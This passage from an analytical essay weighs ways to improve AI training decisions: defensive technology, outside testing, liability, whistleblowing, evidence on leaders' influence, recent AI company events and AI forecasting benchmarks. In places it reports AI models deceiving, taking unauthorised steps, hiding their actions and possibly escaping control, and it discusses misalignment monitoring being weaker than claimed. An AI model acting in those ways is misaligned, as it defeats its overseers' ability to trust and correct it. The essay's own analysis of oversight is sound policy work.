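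Buterin's example of defence against a specific risk is an imagined pandemic in 2042. Monitoring of wastewater and social media has caught two earlier outbreaks. This time, scientists sequence the virus, and within a day people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine with ordinary hospital equipment follow within weeks. Most people carry on as normal because buildings already filter their air. About 60% put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak is over two months later.

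If 60% of people follow the advice, that could be enough to shrink an outbreak when the air is filtered. Suppose that, with filtered air, each infected person passes the virus to 1.5 others on average, and that following the advice cuts a person's onward infections by 70%. The average falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.87, and the outbreak shrinks because this is below 1. Without the filters, the average might start at 3, and the same behaviour would lower it only to 1.74, so the outbreak would keep growing. The filters therefore have to be in place before the outbreak, long before anyone knows which virus they will stop.

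If the chief executive trains a model that later helps someone make a virus, these defences limit the damage even though nobody made a better decision. They do nothing about a model that hides its own actions, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's list also includes automated safety research and stronger information security.

### Institutions that change the decision

An institution can change the training decision without giving the chief executive new technology. Outside testing, for example, changes who produces the evidence. A company's safety team reports to the person whose plans depend on its findings, while an outside tester can work for someone else. The tester may also have tested several companies' models, and so might know whether a handful of unauthorised steps is normal or alarming. A chief executive who wants to wait could also show investors a result from outside the company.

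The UK AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already evaluate abilities related to AI doing AI research, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). But to help with a training decision, testers have to examine the current model before work on its successor starts. Tests required only before release would come too late.

The rules also have to keep up with the technology. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin defended it against claims that it threatened open-source software, but later thought it was too closely tailored to the conditions of its time. DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million, and newer models shifted costs from training to use. Illinois's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>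 operations could become outdated in the same way.

Whistleblower protection stops employers from punishing staff who report a danger to a regulator, so a chief executive can be less confident of keeping one secret. Suppose five people know about the unauthorised steps, and each has a 5% chance of reporting them if the company decides to hide them. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 30%, the chance of at least one report rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The chief executive would then do better to tell the board and the regulator first.

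A less scrupulous chief executive might respond by telling fewer people. If only two people know, the chance of a report falls to 51%, and if nobody runs the test, there is nothing to report. Protection is also of limited use if the regulator has no one who can interpret an unclear result.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, changes who pays for a bad choice. Suppose going ahead adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5 trillion in damage, and waiting three months would remove that risk. The expected damage is $5 billion, more than the $3.75 billion that waiting might cost, so a company that had to pay for all the damage would wait. But a company worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and going ahead still looks cheaper. In this example, liability would persuade the company to run a cheap retest but not to wait three months.

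Buterin favours liability partly because lawmakers would not have to guess which kind of model will be dangerous. He would put much of the liability on users, who decide what the AI does, but accepts that many could never pay for a catastrophe and that developers and companies offering AI as a service could reasonably be held liable too. He also suggests making owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give hospitals, laboratories and data centres a reason to improve their security regardless of what AI companies decide. None of this would restrain armed forces, which governments usually exempt from safety rules and which Buterin considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

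These institutions work better together. Liability and whistleblower protection can both make a company reluctant to look for problems, because a bad result may appear in court or in a newspaper. Compulsory outside testing removes the option of not looking. Tools can also help. Forethought proposes that oversight bodies use AI to compare an institution's internal records with its public claims, inside a secure system that shows people the mismatches but not all the underlying data. It suggests such checks might have prevented the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. The same system could compare a developer's published safety report with its test logs. Oversight bodies with access to the records could try this now, but continuous access to a company's data would probably require a new law.

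### Four ways to speed up a tool

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose four ways to make a useful AI tool arrive sooner. The first is to improve data and evaluation methods. Models learn faster from good examples and a clear measure of success, and developers like to compete on public benchmarks. A group that wants better decision support could collect documented cases of serious mistakes, while one that wants better negotiation tools could write a test for them. Public money already supports related work. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a project on whether AI agents that do not trust one another can design, negotiate and follow binding rules. ARIA, a British research funder, funded the project so that it could help shape a larger programme.

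The second way is scaffolding, the software around a model that breaks a task into steps, supplies tools and checks the results. Building it doesn't require training a new model. The next generation of models may make it obsolete, but it could still be worth building if the improvement it brings comes during a critical few months, or if it produces data that helps train its successor.

Third, people can influence which projects get computing power. As AI does more of the research, progress on a tool will depend more on how much computing power it gets. A company could give automated safety research a fixed share of its chips. But someone has to persuade the company's leaders to do this, so the enabling approach sometimes needs the same access to leaders as the direct one.

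The fourth way is to remove barriers that have little to do with AI. Governments may ignore a good forecasting tool because it is awkward to use, has no reputation or cannot protect their data. A builder might then do more good by designing a better interface or a privacy system than by making the forecasts slightly more accurate. Forethought adds that in large organisations someone usually has to risk their reputation to get a new tool adopted, so builders should find out who that might be and what they would need.

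All four are pointless if companies would build the tools just as quickly anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that nobody is likely to bring an important application forward by decades. But AI has more good opportunities than people and money to pursue them, so the development of almost any tool can be sped up somewhat. The gain may be only weeks or months for obviously profitable products. It could be many months or even years for a tool that is hard to imagine or whose benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for it. A system for monitoring agreements between rivals is a good candidate, because it needs a large upfront investment and a safer world benefits even those who contributed nothing.

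Cybersecurity shows how hard it can be to tell whether such a gap exists. In the recorded conversation, the host, Fin Moorhouse, doubts that AI companies spend too little on security, since they have billions of dollars and a strong interest in protecting themselves. He adds that people worried about existential risk are a tiny group compared with the security industry. Vaintrob replies that governments clearly underinvest, and that biotechnology companies may too. Both could be right, in which case a new security team should probably offer to help a public laboratory before offering to help OpenAI.

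The advantage may also disappear. If philanthropists fund a tool, commercial investors may put their money elsewhere, and automation may soon let anyone reproduce the work with little effort. New kinds of model can also make a tool obsolete, as deep learning did with older translation software. The appendices suggest choosing work that the market neglects, that AI will be slow to automate, or that will remain useful with new kinds of model, such as a good dataset. Even a temporary speed-up can matter if it comes at the right time.

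### When three months changes the order

Suppose AI will make a dangerous capability, such as help with designing a virus, widely available in month 18, and the defence will be in use in month 20. The world is then exposed for two months. If a project brings the defence forward by three months, to month 17, the defence will be in place a month before the danger arrives. By month 24, commercial developers might have caught up, leaving no visible trace of the project, but it would still have prevented those two months of exposure.

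The value of an earlier defence depends on how the harm happens. If each month of exposure carries a 2% chance of an attack, the original two months carry a risk of about 4%. Bringing the defence forward by one month removes about half of that risk, a second month removes the rest, and a third only adds a safety margin. If the harm comes from a single event as soon as the capability appears, a one-month improvement doesn't prevent it, because the defence still arrives in month 19, one month after the capability.

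Nobody knows the dates this precisely. Suppose the defence is expected two months after the danger, but the gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months. The defence then has a 37% chance of arriving first, and the three-month speed-up raises that to 57%. A 20-point gain is large for such a modest change in timing, though much less than the certainty in the simple version.

The example also shows that the project has to speed up the defence in particular, because faster AI progress in general could bring both dates forward and leave their order unchanged. Some tools could speed up the danger too, but this is less likely for negotiation software than for tools that automate research. The relevant date for the defence is when people are using it. A vaccine design finished in month 17 does not protect anyone if factories start production in month 21.

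### Building without anyone's consent

Anyone with the skill and money can start building a forecasting tool, but delaying a dangerous capability requires nearly everyone who could develop it to hold back. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give this as a major reason to concentrate on speeding up good applications. One developer's breakthrough is enough to create the capability, and if one investor turns down a profitable project, another may fund it. Attempts to slow others down also create opponents, while people with very different priorities can support a useful tool.

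By contrast, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would work only if every country and company able to build it agreed, or if someone stopped those that refused. Bostrom raised the same difficulty in 2002, when he asked what safety a majority of countries would gain from banning a dangerous form of nanotechnology if less scrupulous ones went ahead.

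The argument is about building tools, but some tools are useless until rivals agree to use them. A company can use a better safety test alone, and air filters protect the people in one building even if the building next door has none. Automated negotiation, however, needs at least two parties, and a tool for checking on rivals works only if the rivals allow access.

Forethought's sketch of confidential monitoring describes how company A could prove to company B that it has not started training. Both companies have to hire the same AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor reads A's data, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and reports its conclusions to both companies, along with whether it had proper access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The operators then delete A's data. Engineers can build this system without anyone's permission, but if A refuses to open its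 records, B learns nothing about how A is using its chips.

So both sides' consent is needed when the auditor is used rather than when it is built. This still helps if A refused earlier deals only because it feared leaks or couldn't be sure that B would keep its word. If A refused because it expects to win the race, a better auditor won't change its mind. Builders can start where both sides already want the service. Forethought suggests legal and financial audits or supply-chain checks, which would let the technology build up a track record before anyone relies on it for AI.

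A legislature can impose liability or outside testing on companies that object, but it needs a majority to do so, and its rules apply only within its jurisdiction. People can draft a law or train auditors without permission, just as they can build a prototype, but they then have to wait for enough legislators to vote for the law.

Buterin himself moved towards tools that need agreement. He found one criticism of d/acc especially compelling, that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there isn't time to build all the defences, and the world also has to slow the danger. His preferred response is liability, but if that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that lets them run only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all sign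 an approval every week. The approvals would cover every chip at once, so nobody could keep a favoured company running while stopping its rivals.

No individual could set this up, because chip makers would have to install the component, governments would have to require it, and the three bodies would have to accept the job. But once it was in place, development could continue only if all three bodies signed each week, so any one of them could stop it by refusing.

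## Whether a few decisions matter and outsiders can change them

Advising a chief executive is worthwhile only if the executive's choices matter a lot and an outsider can change them. One condition can hold without the other, as when a dictator transforms a country while ignoring all advice, or a mayor listens to researchers but has little effect on the city. Some enabling work, such as installing air filters, doesn't depend on these conditions, but building a better safety test does. Most of the good evidence comes from outside AI, because researchers can't randomly replace the leaders of AI companies, whereas national leaders have sometimes changed by chance.

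### Forces that nobody chose

*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024) argues that the world is still shaped mostly by forces nobody chose. People can plan a building or a vaccination campaign, but they rarely try to steer international politics fifty years ahead, and often fail when they do. A world with nuclear weapons, social media and climate change is probably not what people in the 1870s wanted for their great-great-grandchildren.

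The essay attributes people's limited deliberate influence over the long run to poor understanding of long-run effects, a preference for short-run results, and the difficulty of coordinating. Outcomes are instead shaped partly by old laws and institutions that people once chose but can't easily change, and partly by markets, arms races and the spread of ideas. Factory farming, for example, emerged from millions of separate decisions to buy meat, even though many people find it repugnant. The essay also lists deliberate attempts to shape the world, such as the US constitution and the campaign to abolish slavery. It concludes that the number and competence of supporters don't explain very well which attempts succeeded.

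This is a plausible reading of history, but the essay doesn't measure how much of history each force explains. It also predicts that the balance will change. AI could improve foresight and coordination, or concentrate power in a few hands, enough for somebody to steer history. A group that steered well enough could prevent any later force from displacing it, so a few choices might soon matter far more than any have before. AI could instead intensify competition and leave less room for anyone's values. A company can put its values ahead of profit today partly because rivals can't instantly expand and take its customers, but rivals run by AI might be able to.

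Even if the essay is right about the past, the direct approach could still work. A chief executive who trains a dangerous model because two rivals are about to do the same doesn't control the course of history, but the decision could still change it. The adviser only needs a different choice, or a different person choosing, to lead to a different outcome.

### Leaders who died and leaders who survived

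Ordinary changes of leader make it hard to tell whether individual leaders matter. If growth picks up after a president loses an election, the new president may deserve the credit, or voters may have punished the old one for a recession that was about to end anyway. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying national leaders who died in office from illness or accident between 1945 and 2000. These deaths don't depend on the state of the economy, so the timing of the change is close to random.

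They had enough data on 57 such deaths. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. A death can replace a bad leader with a good one or the reverse, so they measured the size of the changes and ignored their direction. (The average change was almost exactly zero.) If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around these deaths than at other times in the same countries. The variance of the changes was 31% higher than normal.

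From this they worked out how much a leader is worth:

θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

Here θ is the extra growth from a leader one standard deviation better than average, and σ is the standard deviation of annual growth, about 6 percentage points. *J* is the variance of the changes in growth around leaders' deaths divided by the normal variance, which comes to 1.312, and *T* is the number of years compared on each side of a death, which is five. The result is 6 × √(0.312 / 5), or about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. After ten years, that would make an economy about 16% larger. The formula assumes that successive leaders are unrelated in quality. If they tend to be alike, the true effect is larger.

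The statistical evidence is good but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, a result this strong would turn up by chance about 6% of the time on one test and 2% on the other. Repeating the analysis as if each leader had died five or six years earlier showed nothing unusual, which strengthens the evidence.

The effect depends heavily on the kind of government. Among 29 autocrats, the estimate rises to 2.1 points a year, while 22 deaths in democracies had no detectable effect on growth. The effect was largest for autocrats who ruled without political parties, though there were only nine of them. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash. Inflation also changed after autocrats died, but there was no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade or war.

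*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2007) uses the luck involved in assassination attempts to test whether leaders affect political institutions. It covers 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. The paper compares leaders who died with leaders who survived, rather than countries that had an attempt with countries that didn't, because attempts are more common in a crisis. It counts only the 251 attempts in which the attacker used the weapon, since whether a bullet hits is largely luck. In 1939, Hitler escaped a bomb in a Munich beer hall by leaving 13 minutes before it exploded, because bad weather had ruled out a flight and he had a train to catch.

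A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy within a year if an assassination attempt killed its autocrat than if the autocrat survived. Ten years later the gap was 19 points, but after twenty it had mostly faded. Killing the leader of a democracy had no such effect. Whether an attempt succeeded also had no detectable effect on whether new wars began. About three-quarters of attempts failed, and failures seem to have pushed countries slightly away from democracy, so attempts as a whole produced little change.

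Neither study refutes *The Choice Transition*. The growth study removes whatever affects all countries in the same year, so its estimates of leaders' effects exclude growth from a new technology that makes the whole world richer. The essay is about those worldwide changes. A leader can also have a large effect without intending it. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards, but Mao was presumably not aiming for slow growth.

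### From presidents to chief executives

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a method that doesn't rely on leaders' deaths. They measured how closely an outcome such as growth tracked changes of leader, then shuffled the order in which the leaders served, keeping each one's length of service, and measured again. If the real order fits the data better than nearly all the shuffled ones, leaders probably made a difference. They estimate that national leaders' effect on growth is also about 1.5 percentage points a year. Their results for other kinds of leader were much less consistent.

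| Leaders | Outcome | Estimated share of variation due to leaders | Chance of a result this strong if leaders made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All national leaders | Economic growth | 24% | 0.3% |
| In countries that were always autocracies | Economic growth | 23% | 5.3% |
| In countries that switched | Economic growth | 26% | 0.6% |
| In countries that were always democracies | Economic growth | None | 51% |
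| US governors | Property crime | 18% | 3.8% |
| US mayors | Property crime | None | 72% |
| Chief executives | Return on assets | None | 41% |
| Chief executives | Cash holdings | 22% | 3.0% |

One analysis tested whether nine company outcomes depended on who was chief executive, using data from nearly 600 large American companies between 1970 and 2015. Only cash holdings passed the usual 5% threshold, and nine independent tests would have a 37% chance of producing at least one such result by luck. Berry and Fowler point out that companies may be good at hiring, so that most chief executives perform about equally well. The same could be true of democracies and their leaders. If so, the job would still matter a great deal even though the choice between likely candidates would not, and a career advising chief executives could still be worthwhile.

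*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) supports this reading. It examines what happens to Danish companies when their chief executive goes into hospital. The sample covered nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized firms, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen works. Chief executives' absences significantly affected profitability and investment, while those of other senior executives did not have similar effects. Chief executives mattered more in growing firms and in industries that depend on skilled people, which describes AI companies well. However, the study measures the effect of a chief executive being absent, not how a company's decisions would change if a more cautious person held the job.

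Profit is also the wrong outcome to measure for the training decision. Two chief executives could earn the same return on assets even if one repeats a worrying test and the other ignores it. Similarly, American governors had detectable effects on state revenue and property crime but not on income or employment, which depend on many more people. Economic growth also depends on many people, so it is a demanding test of a president's influence. The lack of an effect on growth in democracies is therefore weak evidence about decisions a president can make with a few advisers, such as whether to ask a company to delay a model.

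The finding most relevant to AI is that leaders matter most where little restrains them. Frontier AI has few binding rules so far, so the people in charge probably have more freedom than the head of an airline, at least until competitors limit it. That is a reason both to work on their decisions now and to build institutions that restrain them. Jones and Olken note that democratic institutions might have prevented Robert Mugabe's disastrous economic policies in Zimbabwe, but might also have held back Deng Xiaoping's successful ones in China. When the worst outcome is permanent, restraining the worst leaders seems worth some loss of freedom for the best ones.

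Getting the right people into power, one of the four methods of the direct approach, is also difficult because the right people are hard to identify. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) tried to estimate how much individual national leaders contributed to growth and found that few had a statistically significant effect. Even someone who is fairly confident that leaders differ may be unable to tell which ones are good after watching the results for years, and an adviser choosing whom to support at an AI company has to judge much earlier.

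### Mayors who heard the evidence

Outsiders' influence is easier to test, because researchers can offer information to some decision-makers and not others. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) did this with Brazilian mayors, who are directly elected and have considerable power over local policy.

In one experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then give up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in exchange for the result of a real study. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, and those who saw a result generally moved their guesses towards it. They gave more weight to larger studies, though about a quarter didn't change their guesses.

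Changing a guess on a tablet is easy, so the second experiment measured what mayors did. It covered 1,818 municipalities whose mayors were attending a national convention. The researchers invited a random 881 of the mayors to a 45-minute session on reminder letters, which had made people more likely to pay their taxes in several trials. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. Around 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group used reminders, and attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used them by about 10 percentage points.

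That is a large effect for 45 minutes, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 21 points. Some mayors may just have learned that reminder letters exist, or might have adopted them on a recommendation without any evidence. But tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to please the researchers, reported the same increase, and their beliefs about the letters had also become more accurate.

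The gain per invited mayor was 0.38 × 0.10, or about 4 percentage points, compared with half a point for the invented adviser to the chief executive. Being heard had a 10-point effect in both cases, so the effect assumed for the adviser wasn't absurdly optimistic. The adviser's 5% chance of a hearing was much lower than the mayors' 38% attendance rate. It should be lower, because an AI company's chief executive doesn't attend a convention where anyone with a good study can book a room.

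The policy was also very easy to adopt, since reminder letters are cheap, uncontroversial and bring in money, whereas delaying a training run is expensive and controversial. The result applies best to small requests, such as repeating a test under different conditions, made through an organisation that the company already trusts. It is weaker evidence about national leaders, who hear from many more people trying to persuade them with evidence, and almost no evidence about decisions where the leader already knows the facts and has a strong interest in ignoring them.

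### Cities that ignored their own experiments

Producing stronger evidence and showing it to more people may not be enough to change decisions. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) follows up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes in how governments communicate, such as rewording a letter. Although the cities had helped to produce this evidence about their own residents, they adopted the new version in only 27% of cases, or about 20 of the 73.

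The quality of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the ideas that had a positive and statistically significant effect and 25% of those that seemed to make things worse, according to Collins in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*. Adoption rose from 17% for ideas in the bottom third by effect size to 38% for those in the top third, but the sample was so small that this difference could easily be chance. These results don't show that evidence is irrelevant, but DellaVigna and colleagues report that researchers and practitioners who tried to predict them expected evidence to affect adoption much more than it did.

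By far the most useful predictor was whether the trial had changed a communication that the city already sent. A city that already posted a letter every year could put the better wording into the next one, but if the trial had created a new letter, somebody had to decide to keep sending it. The researchers think inertia explains this pattern better than the cost of printing and posting new letters, because the pattern was the same for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send.

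This should change how people build the better safety test. A company that already writes a safety report before every release can add a result to it without creating a new process. If the test needs its own meeting, budget and owner, the company may run it once and then drop it. AI companies reorganise faster than city governments, so inertia may be a smaller obstacle there. But they may also have billions of dollars at stake in keeping their current tests, and no city had a comparable reason to keep its old letter.

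Changing a briefing or review that already happens is probably a better way to influence national leaders than sending a new report. That makes an official who runs the existing process more valuable than a famous expert who visits once. But this evidence comes from cities' decisions about letters, and a crisis can change routines even when years of good evidence have failed to.

### Five decisions at AI companies

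The following decisions help show whether a person, a rule or an incentive made the difference, but not how often leaders or outsiders matter, because they weren't randomly assigned and all of them made the news.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the formal power to do this because it controlled the nonprofit that controlled the company. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and all but one of the directors behind the dismissal left the board.

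A few OpenAI directors used their formal power to remove Altman, but employees' incentives led to the decision being reversed. Many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, though loyalty to Altman may have mattered as much. An adviser who had spent years earning the directors' trust would have persuaded them without controlling the outcome, because the directors' power depended on staff being willing to work for whoever they appointed.

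Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that the organisers of a critical public statement cited in November, as The Next Web reported. Anthropic most likely did this to keep up with rivals, which fits its chief executive's later call for legislation that would bind them too. Different leaders might still have kept the promise. But because Anthropic had written the rule itself and could drop it, advisers who helped to write it had achieved less than they may have thought.

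OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like a success for rules. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters also reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had a standard, a test that could detect a failure, and someone prepared to apply it. But all three were inside the company, and its leaders could have overruled them.

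How much this proves depends on what OpenAI gave up. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, only about a month after the shelved model's planned launch. Releasing a deceptive model would also have been bad for business. So OpenAI may have had a commercial incentive to follow the rule, or only a weak one to break it. A harder test would be whether a company shelves its best model when a rival is ahead and no replacement is nearly ready.

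On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced the firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

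The public evidence doesn't settle whether the researchers lost their jobs because of a confidentiality rule, as OpenAI says, or managers used the rule to get rid of inconvenient people, as the researchers say. Either way, getting a thoughtful person into an influential job is a less durable achievement than it seems, because the company can end the job in a day. Outside evaluators have a related problem when they depend on information from employees who can't be sure what they are allowed to share.

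METR's work shows how much an outsider can learn when a company cooperates. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

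No outsider could have reached that last conclusion from published documents, so access clearly improved the evidence. It is much less clear that access changed a decision. Anthropic's conclusion held up under review, though much of its reasoning did not, and METR had no power to delay a model. The review would have had more force if a law or company policy had already specified what must happen when an evaluator finds the evidence inadequate.

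## Whether the tools can arrive and be adopted in time

A forecasting tool or a better safety test helps only if it works, the right people use it in time, and it changes the decisions it was meant to inform. The time available depends partly on which fields AI changes first. If AI transforms forecasting and negotiation before it transforms AI research, decision-makers may have years of practice with the tools before they face the hardest choices. If AI research is transformed first, they may get the tools too late to learn how far to trust them.

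### Three paths

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three hypothetical paths. In the first, the "silent" intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve very rapidly. Governments and companies then have to deal with extremely advanced AI, possibly outside anyone's control, using roughly today's institutions. In the second, AI speeds up the economy and scientific research first. Some people become trillionaires, many others lose their jobs, and society learns by trial and error to handle AI systems that act on their own. In the third, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, mostly by working in the background of platforms they already use.

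The first path suits the direct approach best. The people and procedures in place now would still be there, so an adviser who had spent years earning the chief executive's trust could use that trust when the training decision came up. Some enabling work would also be urgent, and the essay singles out preparations for automating safety research and for a coordinated slowdown. It suggests leaving most other preparation until superintelligent AI can help, which assumes that this AI is safe.

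If the economy changes first, the adviser's contacts become less useful, because different groups may hold power by the time the intelligence explosion starts. The future chief executive will still need advice, but nobody knows yet who that will be. Governments may also struggle to keep up with industry. For this path, the essay mostly suggests enabling work, such as legal frameworks for AI agents and measures that keep power reasonably balanced among humans.

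The third path favours tools most, and it makes some direct work less useful. A procedure for how a safety board reads memos and votes might become obsolete once AI does most of the reading. The essay advises giving less priority to plans that rely on how groups make decisions today, and laying the groundwork for much more ambitious coordination.

People may be able to influence which path the world takes. The essay describes the silent path as unusually dangerous, and suggests speeding up other uses of AI so that people have better tools before superintelligence arrives. A forecasting project could therefore be worth funding even for someone who thinks the silent path is likely, as long as it isn't inevitable.

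### Betting on the sudden path

Preparing only for superintelligence is an implicit bet on something close to the silent path. Forethought thinks this bet is poorly supported, though not clearly wrong. Today's AI already seems nearly capable enough for some important changes. Technology rarely advances in one huge jump, so AI well short of superintelligence should be able to change a lot.

Adoption can also be quick. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, the newsletter version of the same essay, notes that about a billion people were using chatbots every week three years after ChatGPT's launch. A forecasting tool would need far fewer users, because journalists could pass on its results, just as weather forecasters pass on the benefits of satellite data to people who never look at it.

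The other reason to bet on the silent path is leverage, meaning how much a given effort would improve the outcome in a particular scenario. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect* argues that if AI takes off fast, the danger never looks much more obvious beforehand than it does now, so people who already worry about it would do most of the alignment research. In a slower takeoff, weaker systems would show many of the problems first, and more people would work on them. But Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that longer timelines give people time to build up resources before the critical period.

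As a rough guide, someone who gives the silent path a 25% chance should concentrate on it only if effort there does more than three times as much good as effort on the other paths. Forethought doubts that the difference is that large, because proposals for silent scenarios often seem underwhelming, though it admits that this judgement is subjective.

The best reply is that AI research could speed up enormously inside a few companies while everyone else carries on at the usual pace, and this wouldn't require a single breakthrough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also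 expects that for most people, things like drug trials and election dates will still set the pace of change.

In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes a fast-takeoff view in which physical technology barely improves during the software explosion. AI companies might see smooth, rapid growth on their internal charts, while a minister might see very little until the explosion was nearly over. So even if Forethought is right that technology seldom jumps, most governments could still experience a sudden change.

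Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* supports the economy-first order, and Forethought cites it for that purpose. But the most valuable use of AI doesn't have to be the earliest. AI companies probably started using AI for programming early because their staff could check the results themselves and didn't need anyone's permission to change how they worked.

The reply mainly weakens the case for tools aimed at slow institutions. If AI companies change much faster than everyone else, they can also adopt tools much faster, and they make the training decision. In that case, a builder would do better to offer a safety test to the five leading developers than to design a forecasting service for a parliament.

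### AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasting has the best evidence of any epistemic tool because people can score forecasts. The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests on events that haven't happened yet, so bots can't find the answers online. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

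| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points in the summer, but a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. That figure implies that the true difference could plausibly be about six points in either direction. Even a six-point gap would be much smaller than the 20-point gap a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot. Most bots were also much worse than the top ten, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1. Anyone buying forecasts from a bot therefore needs to know which bots have good records.

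Bots have done even better in the seasonal Metaculus Cup. In September a bot won for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But the humans who enter aren't necessarily the world's best, and luck matters a lot in a single tournament.

A separate benchmark shows a similar result but has a weaker human comparison. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions in the autumn. Earlier in the year, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*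 had extrapolated that parity would come in November 2026. If the July result is right, AI reached parity a few months sooner than that.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but it can also test AI on its clients' questions. It says AI has not matched its forecasters on those questions, though it admits the sample is small.

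Dominus (2026) notes in *The copier line* that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and that forecasters see the market's price before they answer. Among forecasters with enough finished questions to judge, 442 scored worse than the price and none reliably beat it, and neither did the superforecasters. So on a question that already has a busy market, an AI forecast may add very little to the price, which anyone can look up for free.

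But no prediction market covers whether one company's retest will find unauthorised steps, and for questions like that AI's main advantage is cost. A superforecaster team can charge over $10,000 and take a week. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a trial of an AI service that took five minutes and cost $8. At those prices, a safety team could ask a hundred precise questions for $800 instead of over $1 million, and repeat them whenever the evidence changed. Even if AI never became more accurate than people, it would make expert forecasts practical for decisions that currently have none.

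### The forecasts a chief executive would need

Most tournament questions are about what will happen, but the chief executive in the training decision needs to know what would happen after waiting and after going ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like these. The institute's experts think the systems have improved but are still worse than top superforecasters, and the institute is working on a better measurement.

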